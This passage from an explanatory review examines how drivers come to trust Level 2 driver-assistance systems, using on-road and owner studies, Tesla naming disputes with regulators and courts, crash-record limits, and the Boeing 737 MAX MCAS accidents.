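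Some of the new beliefs may also have been wrong. Trust in the cars at night fell from 3.61 to 3.28, although nobody drove at night and the study contains no evidence that these cars did worse in the dark. Only the Mercedes could adapt to a lower speed limit, so the right level of trust in that situation depended on the make. Trust there did not change significantly, and because the questionnaire covered Level 2 cars in general, it could not show whether people had learned this difference between makes.

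### Trust and perceived risk on real motorways

In *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation* (2022), Stapel, Gentner and Happee had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla on an 83-kilometre route near Delft and Rotterdam, partly by hand and partly with driver support. The support kept the car's distance from traffic and nudged the steering towards the middle of the lane, but it could not keep the car in the lane without the driver's help. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked how much the driver trusted the situation as a whole and, when the support was on, the automation. Drivers also squeezed a sensor under the thumb whenever they felt at risk. Toyota funded the research and employed one of the three researchers.

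With the support on, trust in the situation averaged 84% of the scale and trust in the automation 75%. Trust in the situation was about three points lower on the busy motorway than on the quiet one, while trust in the automation did not differ significantly between roads. This conflicts with the simulator experiment in *No Risk No Trust*, where people trusted the automation most in low-risk driving situations. Ordinary Dutch traffic may not have varied enough in danger to affect drivers' trust in the automation. Drivers on the road also answered separate questions about the car and the situation, which may have helped them distinguish the two.

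The drive did not significantly change questionnaire ratings of trust or perceived risk. Trust went from 66% to 72% among the 12 people new to such systems, and from 62% to 61% among the 18 with experience. Stapel and colleagues suggest that an hour may have been too short to change opinions, or that the experiment's description of the support features had already given people accurate expectations. The study had no comparison group that went without this introduction, so neither explanation can be ruled out. The questionnaires also covered the automation in general, so they could have missed the kind of change between situations that Walker found.

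Drivers' sense of risk was a poor guide to how closely they were following the vehicle in front. On the busy motorway, driver support cut the number of times the car came within 0.8 seconds of that vehicle from about 66 an hour to 42, and the reduction was larger on the quiet motorway. Drivers pressed a sensor to signal risk in only 3% of these moments, and their reports of risk did not differ between automated and manual driving. The 3% figure is probably too low, because many drivers had trouble with the sensor and half admitted that they sometimes forgot to press it. Still, people who don't feel endangered when following too closely won't notice when a car protects them from it. They could learn of that benefit only from a description of the system or a record of their own driving.

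The Corolla's drivers did not act as if they trusted the car blindly. They steered against the lane support about three times a minute and kept a foot on or above the pedals 66% of the time that cruise control was on. In the simulator, by contrast, Körber and colleagues' trust-promoting introduction led people to look away from the road. Those drivers had a second task to do and Level 3 automation, which allows drivers to look away, whereas the Corolla required hands on the wheel and its drivers had a researcher sitting behind them.

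Stapel and colleagues also suggest that constant small disagreements with the system over steering may remind drivers of its limits. They could not test this, and drivers who had more disagreements did not report less trust. If this is right, drivers may learn more about a system's limits when they often have to correct it than when it runs smoothly and rarely fails.

Reliance could also change when trust did not. Drivers took their feet off the pedals more in the second stretch of motorway than in the first, although their trust in the automation had not risen. The busy stretch nearly always came second, so they may have wanted to sit more comfortably by then.

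The study cannot help determine whether perceived risk is simply low trust, because the correlation between the two is described as strong and positive in the discussion but strong and negative in the conclusion. Other research would predict a negative correlation.

### What owners learn over weeks and months

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, measured how long drivers take to learn adaptive cruise control. In the on-road study mentioned earlier, 15 people new to the system drove one route ten times. Their trust and their own sense of having learned the system followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice closes the same proportion of the remaining gap, so most of the change comes early. If each doubling closed half the gap, half would remain after two drives, a quarter after four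 and an eighth after eight. Trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours, and did not decline afterwards.

This agrees with the simulator evidence that trust grows when people know a system's limits beforehand. But everyone had read the manual, so the study doesn't show how much the manual contributed. Levelling off on one route also doesn't mean that people knew the system. By the fifth drive, they had met most of what they could encounter on that road, but not the limits they might find on others.

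Owners drive on many roads and don't have to read the manual. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and analysed the knowledge of 37. Six times over six months, these owners answered 20 true-or-false questions about the system, rated their confidence in each answer, and described how the car would behave in three situations. Of these 23 items, eight concerned what the system does and 15 its limits.

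| | First week | Week 4 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on what the system does | 89.5% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| Correct on its limits | 57.5% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Correct overall | 68.6% | 73.7% | 74.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 79.4% | 84.1% |

Owners' confidence clearly rose (p < 0.001), but the evidence that their knowledge rose is weaker (p = 0.08). The 95% confidence interval for the overall change in knowledge runs from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of nearly 14. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2022), the research charity that published the study, says in its summary that owners' understanding improved, but the result is too uncertain to support such a definite claim.

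The remaining misunderstandings were mainly about the system's limits. The test covered whether it detects stopped vehicles, motorcycles away from the middle of the lane, and objects such as traffic cones. Owners got between eight and nine of the 15 items on limits right at the start and about ten after half a year of ownership. Guessing every true-or-false answer and leaving the three situations blank would give an average score of six.

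Carney and colleagues converted confidence ratings on a four-point scale into percentages, so "moderate confidence" counts as 75%. A score of 84% therefore doesn't mean that owners expected to be right 84% of the time, and comparing it with the 75% they got right would not measure overconfidence. The growing gap between confidence and accuracy is more informative, because each was measured on the same scale throughout.

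Carney and colleagues also sorted the owners into four groups by their final scores:

| Final knowledge and confidence | Owners | Knowledge, first to last | Confidence, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| High knowledge, high confidence | 10 | 75% to 91% | 74% to 94% |
| High knowledge, lower confidence | 8 | 63% to 88% | 72% to 75% |
| Lower knowledge, high confidence | 12 | 71% to 67% | 71% to 90% |
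| Lower knowledge, lower confidence | 7 | 63% to 52% | 62% to 71% |

Much of the apparent split between owners who improved and owners who got worse comes from how they were grouped. The groups were based on the last test, so anyone who happened to do well on it landed in a high-knowledge group and appears to have improved, while anyone who had a bad day appears to have declined. The third row is worrying even without the comparison over time, because a third of the owners finished with many mistaken answers and little doubt about them, and so would have no obvious reason to open the manual.

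After the six months, 27 of the owners drove a simulator in which the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car drifting towards the hard shoulder. Their knowledge scores did not predict how quickly they reacted. When the researchers added drivers from an earlier study, some with extensive training and some with very little, higher scores went with faster reactions in all three events. The trained drivers knew more than the owners and reacted faster to the motorcycle. This suggests that a good introduction can teach things that six months of ownership does not, but the earlier study formed its groups partly by screening people, so training may not explain the whole difference.

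The findings from owners seem to contradict Beggiato and Krems's simulator experiment, in which drivers who started with mistaken ideas about the system came close to a realistic understanding after three drives. This is probably because the two groups met the system's limits at different rates. In the simulator, the failures were built into a 56-km track. Suppose an owner drives 3,000 km with cruise control in six months, and a particular limit appears once every 10,000 km on average. The chance of never meeting it in that time is e⁻⁰·³, or about 74%, so roughly three in four such owners would have to rely on what they had read or heard about it.

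AAA (2022), the motoring organisation, responded to the study by advising drivers, among other things, never to rely on the technology and to drive as if the car did not have it. This would protect someone who wrongly expects the car to brake for a cone. But drivers who took the advice literally would also give up the system's benefits, including the longer following distances in the Dutch study. The advice also doesn't identify which situations need most care, and the owners' test scores suggest that they lacked this knowledge.

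### Product names as introductions

A product's name is the only introductory information that nearly every user receives. Buyers may skip the manual, but they see the name in advertising and on the order form, hear it in conversation, and keep using it long after they have forgotten a salesperson's explanation.

In 2019, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey that asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, identified only by name. For Tesla's Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other system. More drivers therefore thought hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot than with Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only one of the five designed for it at the time.

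The survey recorded beliefs about names, mostly from people who didn't own the cars. Some may also have recognised Autopilot and answered from what they had heard about Tesla. Singer and Jenness's 2020 experiment for the AAA Foundation avoided that problem by using invented names. People learned about the same system either as "AutonoDrive", with training that stressed its abilities, or as "DriveAssist", with training that stressed its limits. In the first group, 42% thought the name suggested a car that could drive itself, compared with 11% in the second. Because the name and training changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects on how people expected to use the system.

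Maureen Vogel of the US National Safety Council, quoted in AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn’t Equal Perfect*, advises against terms such as "autopilot" because they could lead drivers to give up responsibility to the machine. The survey makes this plausible, but it does not show how many owners act on the belief. Walker and colleagues suspected that their participants expected too much because of media coverage and manufacturers' claims, such as Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars", but had not asked them what they had read.

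### Regulators and courts on Tesla's claims

Official proceedings against Tesla have dealt with both how its systems perform and what the company has told people about them. In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed a long investigation of Autopilot crashes. It found a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and said the name "Autopilot" might lead people to trust the system too much.

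NHTSA's investigations of Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires supervision, have been about the system's performance. According to a Xinhua report reposted by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas with the system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In October 2025, it opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million, based on 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A preliminary evaluation can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable safety risk. The violation reports are mainly evidence about the car. They are evidence about trust only where a driver had time to intervene and did not, and the total doesn't separate out those cases.

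In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. In February 2026, the department announced that it would not impose the suspension and that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. The finding established that the terms broke the state's advertising rules, but it did not require proof that any particular driver had relied on the terms and crashed.

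In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue Tesla as a class over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. The court did not rule on whether the statement was true. The drivers have since asked the full court to take up the class question, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

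Like the court, researchers who study owners rarely know which advertisements, videos or web pages a person saw before buying the car, and people's memories of them are unreliable. In Körber's simulator study, everyone in a group received the same introduction, so a difference between the groups could be traced to the introduction.

### What crash records can and cannot show

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further deadly crashes in which filings to NHTSA listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. The federal records are partly redacted, which limits what outsiders can learn from them. Even complete records would show only that the system was on, not what the driver believed about it.

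Counting every death in a car with Full Self-Driving as a case of overtrust would misclassify crashes in which the driver had overridden the system. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which examines US accidents independently of the regulator, found that this had happened in one fatal crash, according to Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

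Suppose investigators could interview 100 drivers after crashes and found that 50 had believed the car could manage without them. Whether the belief made crashes likelier would depend on how common it was among similar drivers who had not crashed:

| Share of crash-free drivers with the same belief | Odds of the belief, crashed drivers compared with crash-free drivers |
|---|---|
| 48% | 1.1 times as high |
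| 25% | 3 times as high |
| 10% | 9 times as high |

In the first row, the belief is almost as common among people who never crashed, so it explains very little. In the last row, it is a strong warning sign, though people who hold it might also drive faster or use the system more. Investigators seldom have the figures in the left-hand column. An owner survey could supply them if it asked the same questions and recorded how far each person drove with the system on.

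### Pilots who were not told: the Boeing 737 MAX

Tesla's critics object that the names of its driver-assistance systems overstate what they can do. Boeing, by contrast, left a function of the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, out of the manual and the training that pilots received before flying the new model. The function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), could push the aircraft's nose down during manual flight when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

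On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a false reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 final report. One was the absence of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training, which made it harder for crews to respond properly. Others included reliance on a single sensor, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, a missing alert, and faults in maintenance and record-keeping.

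The missing information therefore contributed to the accident, but the report does not list it as the sole cause. The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew had not been told about MCAS either and did not know why the aircraft was behaving as it was. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they still recognised what it was doing, switched off the electric control of the tail surface that MCAS was moving, and landed safely.

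In a separate 2019 report, the NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had assumed pilots would quickly apply an existing procedure. When Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, it reproduced the nose-down movement but not the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger at the same time. The test pilots therefore had an easier problem to diagnose than the pilots of Flight 610. Driving simulator studies have the same weakness when researchers present a single failure without the confusion that might surround it on the road.

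After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded airlines of the procedure, and Boeing described MCAS to operators. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again responded to a false sensor reading, this time on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people. Investigators later disagreed about how much the crew's handling of the aircraft contributed to the crash. By then pilots had more information than the Lion Air crew had been given, but reading a notice does not give a pilot practice, and the drivers studied by Hergeth and colleagues needed preparation most for their first take-over.

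Trust calibration has little meaning for a function that users don't know exists. The Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS, so they could not have trusted it too much or too little, and a questionnaire about their trust in the aircraft would not have revealed what they didn't know. They could not have learned about it safely through experience either, because a pilot might fly the 737 MAX for years before a sensor failed.
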